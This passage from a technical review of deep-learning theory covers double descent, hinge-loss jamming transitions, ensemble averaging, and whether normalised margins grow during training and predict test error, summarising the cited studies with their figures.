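A temperature fitted on one kind of data may also be wrong for another. Hekler and colleagues blurred and otherwise corrupted ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. At the two highest levels, temperature scaling increased EVA's calibration error by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points. EVA was underconfident at first, so scaling raised its confidence. On corrupted pictures, however, its accuracy fell relative to its confidence, which already brought the two closer together, and scaling then raised its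 confidence too far.

### When test error rises too

In other experiments, widening a network does make its predictions worse over a range of widths. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained five-layer convolutional networks whose successive layers have k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, and 18-layer ResNets built on the same pattern. To add label noise, they replaced a fixed share of the training labels with random wrong ones, and they measured the error on correct labels. They trained for much longer than Poggio and colleagues. The five-layer networks trained for 500,000 steps with batches of 128 pictures, or about 1,280 epochs on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

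On CIFAR-10 without added label noise, the test error levelled off around the fitting threshold, which agrees with the flat curve of Poggio and colleagues. With 10% or 20% of the labels wrong, the error fell, rose to a peak near the threshold, and then fell again as the networks grew wider. This pattern is called double descent.

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit its training data, so fitting wrong labels distorts its predictions everywhere. A much wider network can fit the data in many ways, and SGD tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with little damage elsewhere. They offer this as an intuition, not a proof, but one of their experiments supports it. They trained five ResNets, each with its own random label noise, and combined their predictions by vote. This reduced the error most near the threshold, where a single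 network should be most sensitive to its particular noise.

*Deep Double Descent* locates the interpolation threshold using effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with near-zero error. This number depends on the labels and the training time as well as the number of weights. Noisier labels, data augmentation and more training examples all move the peak in test error towards wider networks. A width well past the peak on one training set can therefore be at the peak on a larger one, and for some widths, four times as much data did not improve the test error.

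Test error can also peak during training. In a large enough network, it may fall, rise as the network begins to fit the wrong labels, and then fall again. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found this in ResNets on CIFAR-10 only when more than about 2.5% of the labels were wrong. Stopping each network at its best epoch usually removes the peak in test error as width increases, although Nakkiran and colleagues found that it remained for ResNets on CIFAR-100.

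Even without added label noise, Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak in test error on CIFAR-100 for both ResNets and five-layer networks, and *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found one too. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and its classes are harder to tell apart. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the underlying cause is a mismatch between the model and the data, and that label noise is one way to produce it.

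Results for unaltered CIFAR-10 are also mixed. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports a peak for five-layer convolutional networks trained on all 50,000 images, and links it to labelling errors already in the dataset. It also found that error fell steadily with width on MNIST without added noise. Unaltered CIFAR-10 therefore seems to be a borderline case, where training details may determine whether the curve is flat or has a small peak.

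The test loss can peak as a network widens even when the test error does not. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports clear double descent in the test loss of ResNets widened on CIFAR-100, but not in their test error. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also shows the cross-entropy of a ResNet on CIFAR-100 falling again at large widths. The rise that Poggio and colleagues saw may therefore be one side of a peak, and test loss does not necessarily keep rising with width.

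*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) isolated the part of the peak that comes from overconfidence by training five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. No classifier can predict such labels, so the best possible cross-entropy is log 10, or 2.303, which a network achieves by giving every class the same probability. At width k = 14, near the threshold, networks trained by SGD had a mean test loss of 8.659. Their predictions and the uniform ones would both be right about one time in ten, so the error rate would not show the difference.

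They then trained networks of the same width, adding random noise at each step and penalising large weights, and averaged the probabilities from eight such runs. The averaged prediction had a loss of 2.303. With 20% label noise, the same method removed the pronounced peak in the test loss. Because the method changes the training as well as averaging the predictions, averaging alone may not explain these results. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged 16 ordinary SGD networks trained on random labels, the loss still rose between widths 10 and 14.

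The flat error curve of Poggio and colleagues thus depended on favourable data: labels that were almost all correct, few classes and many pictures of each. In their appendix, a network with 188,810 weights, trained on only 2,000 CIFAR pictures with the square loss, did overfit in classification error. This experiment differed from the main one in both the loss and the amount of data, so it is unclear which caused the overfitting.

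People who train large models may rarely see the double descent peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear when researchers compare language models or vision transformers of increasing size, and suggests that early stopping and other regularisation may be why.

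## Hinge-loss networks on either side of the fitting threshold

Test error can peak at the fitting threshold even when the training loss reaches exactly zero and training stops by itself. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2019), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, showed this with fully connected ReLU networks that sort MNIST digits into odd and even. They reduced each image to its first ten principal components, because using all 784 pixels would have put most of the weights in the first layer. Large networks trained on all the data still classified more than 90% of the digits correctly.

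Their loss was the squared hinge, ½ max(0, 1 − m)². Like the plain hinge, it is zero when the margin m is at least 1. Below 1 its slope is −(1 − m) instead of a constant −1, so the loss has no corner, and an example's influence fades as its margin approaches 1. At a margin of 0.9 the slope is −0.1. At a margin of −10 the slope is −11 and the loss is 60.5, compared with a loss of 11 for the plain hinge. Badly misclassified examples therefore have more influence than under the plain hinge, but far less than under the exponential loss.

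### Each training example as a constraint

Both hinge losses reach zero only if every training example has a margin m of at least 1. Training is a search for weights that satisfy one constraint per example, and ends when it finds them. The same mathematics describes soft grains in a box, where two overlapping grains store an energy of half the squared overlap. If the box has enough room, the grains move apart until the energy is zero. If it doesn't, they jam while some still overlap. In a network, the weights correspond to the positions of the grains and 1 − m to the overlap, so adding training examples or removing weights makes the system more crowded.

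The transition is abrupt. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* reports experiments on networks with about 8,000 weights, trained on random inputs with random labels. Training satisfied every constraint when there were fewer than 2.8 examples per weight, but with more than 2.9 it left about 0.75 constraints per weight unmet, or roughly 6,000 in all. Just past the transition, few of the examples with unmet constraints were misclassified, since an example with a margin of 0.9 breaks its constraint but is still classified correctly.

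A counting argument suggests why training with enough weights does not get stuck at a minimum with positive loss. At such a minimum, the loss cannot curve downwards in any direction. Each unmet constraint adds upward curvature in only one direction. In the ReLU networks, the curvature of the outputs pushed the loss downwards in about half of all directions. Kinks in the ReLU function held the weights in place in a fifth to a quarter of all directions, leaving about a quarter that only unmet constraints could stabilise. Training can therefore get stuck only if there is at least one unmet constraint for every four weights. Since there are never more unmet constraints than examples, four weights per example should be enough.

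The fractions come partly from measurements on trained networks, so this is not a proof. The bound is also loose. The measured threshold was about 0.35 weights per example for random labels. For MNIST it was lower still, and the number of weights needed grew more slowly than the number of examples. These thresholds mark where training can find weights that fit the data. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (2024) instead calculates whether such weights exist at all, for an idealised network.

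Cross-entropy has no such end point. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) solved the learning dynamics under both losses for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They made strong assumptions, including that each class consists of copies of a single input. Under the plain hinge loss, the output grows exponentially until it reaches 1 and then stops, whereas under cross-entropy it keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of training time. Cross-entropy training therefore needs a time limit, which blurs the transition because networks slightly above the threshold may not finish fitting in time.

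However, the location of the threshold hardly depends on the loss. On random data, cross-entropy after one million steps and the squared hinge after two million gave very similar thresholds. This comparison is rough, since the cross-entropy networks also used batch normalisation and a different optimiser. Replacing cross-entropy with the squared hinge in a strong CIFAR-10 network also left accuracy about the same. The error was 3.72% with cross-entropy and between 3.61% and 3.82% in three runs with the squared hinge.

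### Test error as the network grows

Spigler and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 digits, with between 1 and 3,000 units per layer. As they added weights, the test error fell, then rose to a sharp peak at the fitting threshold, then slowly fell again. With more training digits, both the threshold and the peak moved to larger networks.

They also recorded the lowest test error that each network reached at any time during training, and this curve had no peak. The gap between the two curves measures how much a network overfits by training to the end. It was small for small and large networks and wide only around the threshold, so that is where early stopping helps most. (In practice, one would have to choose the stopping point on separate validation data, which would do slightly worse.)

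Training with the squared hinge thus came to an end, but the classification error still overfitted. By contrast, when Poggio and colleagues widened networks trained with cross-entropy, the test loss rose while the classification error stayed flat. The loss function may not explain this difference, because the images, training time and batch size also differed.

### How large the outputs are when training stops

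Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) studied the threshold in more detail in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*. They trained networks of depth five on 10,000 digits, again with the squared hinge and ten numbers per image, and tested them on 50,000 other digits. Training used the whole training set at every step, for up to two million steps. They trained networks of each size 20 times, from different random initial weights. Just above the threshold, the outputs at the end of training were enormous.

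If outputs had to keep a typical size of 1, a network with barely enough weights to fit its training data could give every example only a tiny positive margin. Geiger and colleagues assume that this margin grows in proportion to N − N*, where N is the number of weights and N* is the threshold. The loss reaches zero only when the margins reach 1, so training has to enlarge the outputs by a factor proportional to 1/(N − N*). A network 1% above the threshold would need outputs ten times as large as a network 10% above it. If a test digit is misclassified with margin −1, its squared hinge loss is 2. Making the outputs ten times larger changes the margin to −10 and raises the loss to 60.5.

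The measured output sizes fit this law, although the researchers adjusted N* to make the fit as straight as possible. Shorter runs cut off the growth near the threshold, which is consistent with the benefit of early stopping there.

Larger outputs alone do not change predictions, so a peak in test error also requires the boundary between the classes to move. Geiger and colleagues argue that this boundary varies greatly from run to run near the threshold. That seems plausible, since a network with barely enough weights to fit the training data presumably has to bend its boundary around the hardest examples. However, they do not derive the height of the peak.

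### Averaging twenty networks

Well above the threshold, Geiger and colleagues fitted the test error with the formula

0.054 + 6.4 N^(−1/2) − 49 N^(−3/4).

This gives an error of about 6.6% at 100,000 weights, 5.9% at a million and 5.4% in the limit. The last term is a substantial correction, since the excess over the limit shrinks by a factor of 2.4 from 100,000 to a million weights, whereas N^(−1/2) alone would give 3.2. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks of the same size made the test error nearly flat above the threshold. So averaging could provide most of the improvement that a single network gained from extra weights, without enlarging the networks.

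The explanation that Geiger and colleagues propose is random variation between trained networks, which comes from their random initial weights. It has three steps:

1. How far a training step on one example changes the output on another depends on a quantity called the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of the output's gradients at the two inputs. In a very wide network this kernel is almost the same for every random start. In a network with h units per layer it behaves like an average over h random terms, so it varies by about 1/√h. The number of weights grows as h², which makes the variation about N^(−1/4).
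2. The trained outputs, and with them the boundary, vary by about the same proportion.
3. If the average boundary is close to the best one, shifting it a short distance δ in either direction adds an error of order δ². The variation therefore adds an error of order N^(−1/2).

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, and so halves the added error. Averaging n networks reduces the variation by a factor of √n and the added error by a factor of n. Both reductions matched measurements on a network with about 16,000 weights, where each image was represented by 30 numbers.

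These scaling arguments are not proofs, and for the hinge loss the second step is an assumption. The best check on the exponent compares single networks with the average of 20 networks of the same size, because it avoids estimating the limiting error. When Geiger and colleagues fitted the exponent in that comparison, they got −0.42 instead of −0.5, so the decay is only roughly N^(−1/2). The flat curve for averaged networks supports the proposed cause more directly than any exponent does.

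Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, trained networks with two hidden layers on 5,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the classes merged into two groups. They varied the scale of the initial outputs, which determines whether training changes the network's internal features substantially or hardly at all. The test error peaked at the fitting threshold in both regimes, and averaging 20 networks removed the peak.

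Based on its MNIST results, the 2019 study recommended averaging several networks somewhat above the threshold instead of training one very large one. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, give a reason to doubt this advice. They studied regression with the squared loss on random features, which amounts to a network whose hidden layer keeps its random initial weights. They proved that averaging infinitely many such overparameterised models gives exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. In their experiments, averaged and single networks with the same total number of parameters also had similar errors. These results agree with the idea that width helps by reducing random variation, but they show no special advantage for averaging.

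Averaging did outperform a single wide network when Geiger and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the plain hinge loss. Twenty averaged networks with 64 channels per layer reached about 80.7% accuracy, while a single network with 1,280 channels reached about 77.5%. Together, the twenty had only about a twentieth as many weights between convolutional layers as the single network. Geiger and colleagues suggest that smaller networks benefit from changing their features during training, which the random-feature models of Dern and colleagues cannot do. But Geiger and colleagues also set the step size to 1 divided by the number of channels, so the wide and narrow networks trained under different conditions.

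### Does a second descent rarely occur with hinge losses?

Liu, Cai and Li (2025), in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, state that a model trained with the plain hinge loss "rarely displays a classical double-descent pattern". They argue that the gradient vanishes abruptly once an example clears the margin, which prevents a smooth passage through the threshold. They cite no experiment for this, and their own experiments are on survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death.

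The MNIST results show a clear second descent, but they were obtained with the squared hinge, whose gradient falls continuously to zero at the margin. This difference from the plain hinge can matter. *Critical jammed phase of the linear perceptron* (2019) found that in the perceptron, a network without hidden layers, when there are too many examples to fit, the plain hinge loss has minima where the number of examples exactly at the required margin equals the number of free weights.

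The CIFAR-10 experiment is a more direct test because it used the plain hinge loss. The networks reached the threshold at 24 to 28 channels. Single networks with 40 to 64 channels had a mean accuracy of 67% to 72%, and the widest had about 77.5%, so the error fell by at least five percentage points after the threshold. This is evidence against the claim if the claim is about classification error, but Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned with test loss, which Geiger and colleagues did not report for these networks.

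The claim also fits poorly with another part of Liu and colleagues' argument. They observe that double descent has been sharpest in models that can reach the minimum training loss with finite weights. On separable data, this is possible with the hinge loss but not with the logistic loss.

*Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues, 2025) measured the test loss of a very small system, a circuit of 32 self-adjusting transistors. The circuit was trained to classify points in a plane, using a squared hinge with a shifted margin and 7% of the training labels flipped. As the number of training points was reduced from 64 to 1, with the circuit unchanged, the test hinge loss rose to a peak at five points and then fell sharply. Near the peak, the circuit's output changed most steeply across the plane, so its wrong answers were far on the wrong side of zero.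 Simulated networks with seven or eight trainable weights produced a similar peak.

The circuit's classification error had no peak and rose as the number of training points fell. This differs from the MNIST result but does not cleanly contradict it, because removing training points makes the data easier to fit and also takes away information about the true boundary. The lost information could hide a fall in error that extra weights would have produced.

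In ordinary practice, people may still rarely see a second descent with hinge losses, but the reason may be how they train the networks rather than the shape of the loss. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* reports that early stopping, weight decay and the noise of small batches all prevent the outputs from diverging at the threshold. Dillavou and colleagues likewise saw no peak when they used a standard training method that could not fit the data precisely enough.

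## Margins in deep networks: do they grow, and do they predict test error?

In a linear classifier trained with an exponential-tailed loss, the weights turn towards the max-margin direction as they grow. Lyu and Li (2019) proved a weaker result for deep networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They showed that the normalised margin tends to keep rising after a network has fitted its training data. The evidence that a larger margin lowers test error is much more mixed.

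### Why the normalised margin rises

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies every output by c^L. ReLU networks with L layers and no bias terms have this property. Lyu and Li define the normalised margin as the smallest training margin divided by the L-th power of the whole weight vector's length, which cancels the effect of scale.

Their proof follows a smoothed version of this quantity, log(1/total loss) divided by the same power of the length. Under the exponential loss, the total loss is the sum of e^(−m) over the N training examples, where m is each example's margin. This makes log(1/total loss) at most the smallest margin, and lower by no more than log N. The difference between the smoothed and exact normalised margins therefore shrinks to zero as the weights grow.

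The theorem applies once the total exponential loss is below 1, so every training example is classified correctly. From then on, under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the smoothed margin never falls, and it rises whenever the weight vector changes direction. The same holds for the logistic loss and cross-entropy with a threshold of log 2. For finite steps, the proof requires outputs that vary smoothly with the weights, which excludes ReLU networks.

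Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, whose motion both lengthens and turns the weight vector. The lengthening alone lowers the loss enough to keep the ratio of log(1/total loss) to the vector's length to the power L from falling. Turning lowers the loss further without adding length, so the ratio rises.

In a network of depth L, the norm of the weight vector grows as (log t)^(1/L) with training time t. The outputs scale as the L-th power of this norm, so they grow as log t at any depth, as in a linear classifier. Depth therefore does not prevent the slow rise in logistic loss on misclassified test examples.

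### The limit may be far from the best margin

As training continues, the direction of the weights approaches stationary points of the max-margin problem, where no small change of direction improves the margin to first order. Every such point maximises the margin for a linear classifier, but may not for a deep network.

A network with two ReLU units has output u₁ max(0, v₁x₁) + u₂ max(0, v₂x₂) and is trained on a single input, (1, 2), with label +1. It achieves its largest possible normalised margin, 1, by using only the second unit, with u₂ = v₂. But if v₂ starts negative, the second unit outputs zero and receives no gradient, so its weights never change. If u₁ and v₁ also start positive, they grow without bound during training, and the normalised margin tends to ½.

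Lyu and Li also constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction of the weights circles forever instead of converging. In 2020, Ji and Telgarsky showed that this cannot happen under gradient flow for nearly all networks in practical use.

Many real networks are not homogeneous. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a small residual network might compute u·x + u·Wx, where u and W are weights. Doubling the weights doubles the first term but quadruples the second. When the weights are large, the second term dominates and the network is nearly homogeneous. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, used this to extend the theory to networks with residual connections and to many more activation functions. They proved that, under the exponential loss, a modified normalised margin rises, the direction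 of the weights converges, and its limit is a stationary point of the max-margin problem for the dominant part of the network.

Their theorem requires a lower starting loss than the theorem for homogeneous networks, and how low depends on the size of the smaller terms. They showed that gradient flow reaches a low enough loss in a two-layer residual network that starts from zero weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to Adam and Muon, with margins normalised by other measures of weight size, but again only for smooth networks.

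### Ten thousand epochs on handwritten digits

Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with cross-entropy. At a constant step size, the network fitted its training data after about 100 epochs, and its normalised margin then grew very slowly. To speed this up, they made the step size inversely proportional to the current training loss. The table shows the progress of one network trained this way, with margins divided by the product of the lengths of the layers' weight vectors.

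| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin (× 10⁻⁵) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 | 0.7% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.50 | 0.7% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 13.0 | 0.7% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 46.1 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 118 | 0.9% |

The margin grew about 21-fold, while the test error rose by 0.2 percentage points, or 20 digits if the test set was MNIST's usual 10,000. That rise is too small to mean much, but the error clearly did not improve. Average test accuracy also changed only slightly over ten runs on MNIST and over three runs of a larger network on CIFAR-10. Lyu and Li call the gap between margin bounds and actual error an open problem.

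The larger margin did make the network more robust to large changes in its input. Lyu and Li estimated the smallest change in pixel values that would make the network misclassify each image. On both training and test images, the final network withstood large changes better than the network at epoch 38. For changes smaller than about 0.2, the two performed almost equally on test images. Longer training thus seems to have moved the decision boundary away from images that the network already classified correctly, while correcting few or none of its mistakes.

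A training loss of 10⁻⁸⁸² implies that the smallest training margin was about 2,000. If a misclassified test digit had a negative margin a tenth as large, its cross-entropy would be about 200. If 0.9% of the test digits were like that, they would add 1.8 to the mean test loss, not far below the 2.3 from guessing at random.

Ordinary double-precision arithmetic could not have handled this run, because its smallest positive number is about 10⁻³²⁴. Lyu and Li instead calculated the loss relative to its value in the previous epoch. Most training uses single precision or less, where 1 + e^(−m) rounds to 1 at a margin of about 17. The computed loss on such an example is then exactly zero, and the correct class's output no longer receives a gradient. Prieto and colleagues, in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that these rounding errors can halt learning before test accuracy improves.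 When they changed the softmax to avoid the errors, test accuracy improved even without weight decay. The growth that continues forever in the theorem therefore often stops early in practice because of rounding, not because of the shape of the loss.

### Dividing the margin by spectral norms

A theoretical link between margins and test error came two years before Lyu and Li's theorem. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a counterpart for deep networks of the 1998 margin bound for boosting. With probability at least 1 − δ over n training examples, every network and every γ above zero satisfy

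test error ≤ (share of training margins at most γ) + Õ(‖X‖R log W/(γn) + √(log(1/δ)/n)).

"Test error" means the error on the whole population. ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs, W is the largest layer width, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. If every input has length 1, ‖X‖ is √n, and the main term shrinks as 1/√n.

The spectral complexity R measures how sharply the network's output can change. Its main factor is the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can multiply a vector's length. A second factor grows with the number of layers and with how far the weights are from reference values chosen in advance.

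To prove the bound, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky replace each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. Later layers magnify the resulting error by at most the product of their spectral norms, so an example with a large enough margin keeps its predicted class. The bound then depends on how many matrices the lists must contain, just as the boosting bound depends on the number of small polls.

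Nagarajan (2021) points out in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* that the bound would be false without this normalisation. The bound holds whichever loss was used for training, including the hinge loss. For hinge-trained networks, the guarantee at γ = 1 depends on how large R is when training stops.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky tested the idea by training AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without any regularisation, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The raw margin distributions looked similar, but after division by R and the size of the data, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. During training, the spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but the normalised margins converged.

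Other comparisons also showed that normalised margins reflect the difficulty of a task. Margins were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay made little difference to either the margins or the test error. Task difficulty is a lenient test of margins, though, because we already know that a network trained on random labels will predict badly. It is much harder to tell which of two networks trained on the same correct labels will have the lower test error.

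### Same training error, different test error

Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) took up that harder problem in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*. They trained convolutional networks of identical design to zero error on the same CIFAR-10 images. To vary the test error, they first trained some networks for 30 epochs on partly scrambled labels and started others from larger random weights. More scrambling and larger starting weights both raised test error, but the training cross-entropy of the finished networks did not reflect the increase.

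They then divided each layer's weights by their length, which changes no predictions. Plotted against each other, the training and test cross-entropies of the rescaled networks fell almost exactly on a straight line. For a three-layer network, the line was

test loss = 0.377 + 0.836 × training loss,

and it accounted for 99.98% of the variation. Networks with a lower rescaled loss also tended to have a lower test error.

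The rescaled losses all lie very close to log 10, the loss of random guessing, because rescaling makes the outputs tiny. On MNIST, the average output for the likeliest class fell from 60.6 to 0.027. For outputs that small, the cross-entropy is almost exactly log 10 minus the correct class's lead over the average output of all ten classes. The rescaled loss therefore measures an average normalised margin, but relative to the average output instead of the strongest rival's. The fitted line passes through the point where both losses equal log 10, so it implies that the average lead on test images was about 84% of the average lead on training images.

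Liao and colleagues concluded that classical bounds on the gap between training and test loss are surprisingly tight. But their own control experiment shows that a small gap in the rescaled loss does not imply a small gap in error. A network trained on random labels had zero training error and chance-level test error, yet its rescaled training and test losses were nearly equal because both were close to log 10.

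The ordering of the networks is more useful than the small gap. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) followed up on the ordering with 100 convolutional networks. The area under the curve of sorted normalised margins, which uses the margin of every training example, predicted their relative test performance. The test was narrow because the networks differed only in the scale of their starting weights.

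### Margins inside the network

In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) varied many more training settings and also measured margins at hidden layers. At each layer, they estimated how far an example's activations would have to move before the correct class tied with the highest-scoring other class. The estimate is the difference between the two classes' outputs divided by the length of that difference's gradient. They then divided this estimate by the overall spread of the layer's activations, so that rescaling one layer and undoing it in the next has no effect.

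They summarised the distances at each of four layers by five numbers, including the median and quartiles. A linear regression on the logarithms of these 20 numbers predicted the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy). The table gives the adjusted R², the share of variation in the gap that the regression explains, corrected for the number of inputs.

| Networks | Four layers | Best single layer | Spectrally normalised output margin |
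|---|---|---|---|
| 216 convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 216 ResNets, CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.44 | not calculated |
| 324 ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.95 | not calculated |

The four-layer version still had R² values of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96 on networks left out of the regression. This is strong evidence that margins contain information about the gap, and that some of it is missing from the output-layer margins alone.

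The regression by Jiang and colleagues is weaker evidence that margins can predict the error of a new kind of network. It needs a pool of similar networks whose test accuracy is already known, and they fitted new coefficients for each pool. They also trained every configuration two or three times, so many of the held-out networks probably had near-copies among those used for fitting. And a small generalisation gap need not mean a low test error. Some of the convolutional networks had small gaps because heavy weight decay had lowered their training accuracy.

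### Testing many measures at once

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They systematically varied common training settings to test whether each measure changes with the generalisation gap when only one setting changes. The spectral complexity from the 2017 bound correlated negatively with the gap, so networks with higher complexity tended to generalise better, the opposite of what the bound suggests.

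*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues against judging measures by their average performance, since a good average can hide consistent failure under some conditions. The paper examines 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Every measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of conditions.

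These failures are consistent with the high R² values for margin distributions. Fitting a regression with 20 inputs to one family of networks is much easier than finding a fixed formula that ranks networks correctly whichever setting changes. But only a fixed formula could explain test error, and none of those tested worked in every case.

*Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) argues that small changes in training can substantially alter a generalization measure while barely affecting the network itself. The measures it covers include the inverse margin.

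### The objection from uniform convergence

The spectral bound relies on uniform convergence, which means that training and test performance are close for all classifiers in some set simultaneously. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter found in experiments that the weights can grow with the training set, which makes such bounds worse even as test error falls. They also proved that in some cases no two-sided bound of this kind can work, even if it covers only the classifiers that gradient descent produces.

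A linear example in the same spirit shows why. Each input has one informative coordinate, equal to 0.0224 times the label, and a million noise coordinates that together form a random vector of length 1. There are 1,000 training examples. One step of gradient descent from zero weights, under any of the three losses, makes the weight vector proportional to the sum of the inputs times their labels. Taking the constant as 1, the margins are roughly as follows:

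| Examples | From the informative coordinate | From the example's own noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.5 | +1 | 1.5 |
| New | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Training examples with their noise reversed | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Noise from the other examples changes each margin by only about 0.03, so the classifier makes almost no errors on new data. But it misclassifies all the reversed examples, which were exactly as likely to be drawn as the actual training set. A two-sided uniform bound must also hold for this classifier on the reversed examples, so it must allow a gap of almost 100% between training and test error.

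One reply is that a bound can be useful even if it only caps the test error. Such a bound is consistent with the classifier's error on the reversed examples being far higher than its test error. But the usual proofs of margin bounds control the gap between training and test error in both directions.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) gives a more constructive answer. It uses uniform convergence to bound the error of a simpler stand-in classifier, then bounds the difference between the stand-in and the trained classifier. In the example, the stand-in would keep only the weight on the informative coordinate. This stand-in is easy to bound uniformly because it depends on a single number, and it agrees with the trained classifier on nearly all new inputs. The approach makes uniform convergence usable for examples whose structure is known, but applying it to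 a real network would require finding out which part of the weights acts as noise.

### Setting the margin by hand

All the comparisons of margins with test error so far are correlational, because researchers cannot choose the normalised margin in standard training. In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) controlled it by giving all inputs the same length, fixing the length of each layer's weights after every step, and using the squared loss to push every training margin towards a chosen value.

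They first reproduced the comparison of true and random labels on 1,000 MNIST digits, using fully connected networks. Without limits on the weights, the network trained on true labels had the larger spectrally normalised margins, as in the 2017 experiments. They then fixed the weight lengths and gave the random-label network a target margin 100 times that of the true-label network. The random-label network now had the larger normalised margins, but its test accuracy was 10%, against 81% for the true-label network.

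Another experiment compared two networks with the same design and target margin, both trained on the same 500 digits. One also had to fit 1,000 digits with random labels. The two networks had similar normalised margins on the shared 500 digits, but test accuracy was 35% for the network trained with random labels and 81% for the other. This result shows the practical side of the objection to uniform convergence, because a bound that holds for every network, however it was trained, must be loose enough to cover the worse network and so cannot be tight for the better one.

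Farhang and colleagues got a very different result with networks they had not deliberately made worse. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled digits and varied the normalised margin by changing the scale of the starting weights, by changing the target margin, or by controlling the normalised margin directly. Test accuracy rose with the normalised margin under all three methods, and the three curves nearly coincided. Directly controlling the margin makes this better evidence of a causal effect than any of the correlations, although it comes from small networks, one data set and the squared loss.

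Their explanation treats a trained network as a random draw from all the functions that fit the training data with a given margin. In a very wide network, such a draw is the sum of a fixed function, which grows in proportion to the margin, and random variation, which depends on the size of the weights. When the normalised margin is small, the variation is large compared with the fixed part. If so, averaging many small-margin networks should help as much as enlarging the margin of one, and their experiments on odd and even digits confirmed this. Once the variation is relatively small, increasing the margin further should reduce the error very little. This may be why Lyu and Li saw no gain from a 21-fold increase, though nobody has tested that directly on their networks.

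Lyu and Li raise another possibility, that the output margin is the wrong one to enlarge. They cite Wei and Ma (2020), who proved a bound based on an "all-layer margin" and found that enlarging it did improve test accuracy. This fits the finding of Jiang and colleagues that hidden layers carry extra information.

Nearly all of these results come from convolutional or small fully connected networks. Researchers have begun to measure margins in transformers. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) does so layer by layer in pretrained models, including a vision transformer. At each layer, it fits a linear map to approximate the model's final outputs and calculates the average margin. It uses validation images, so these margins already reflect performance on unseen data and cannot show whether training-set margins would have predicted that performance.

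## Linear models with more features than examples

A linear classifier has one weight for each feature, and a feature is one of the numbers that describe an input. For linear classifiers on Gaussian data, theorists can calculate the test error instead of bounding it, and so work out when the choice of loss matters. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* that with enough features, the choice of loss no longer affects the predictions.

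For labels of ±1, the squared loss (y − f(x))² equals (1 − m)², where m = y f(x) is the margin, so it penalises margins above 1 as well as below. If there are more features than examples, gradient descent on the squared loss from zero weights reaches the minimum-norm fit, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. The logistic loss leads to the max-margin direction instead, as does the hinge loss with vanishing weight decay. With enough features, the minimum-norm and max-margin classifiers are the same.

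### When every example is a support vector

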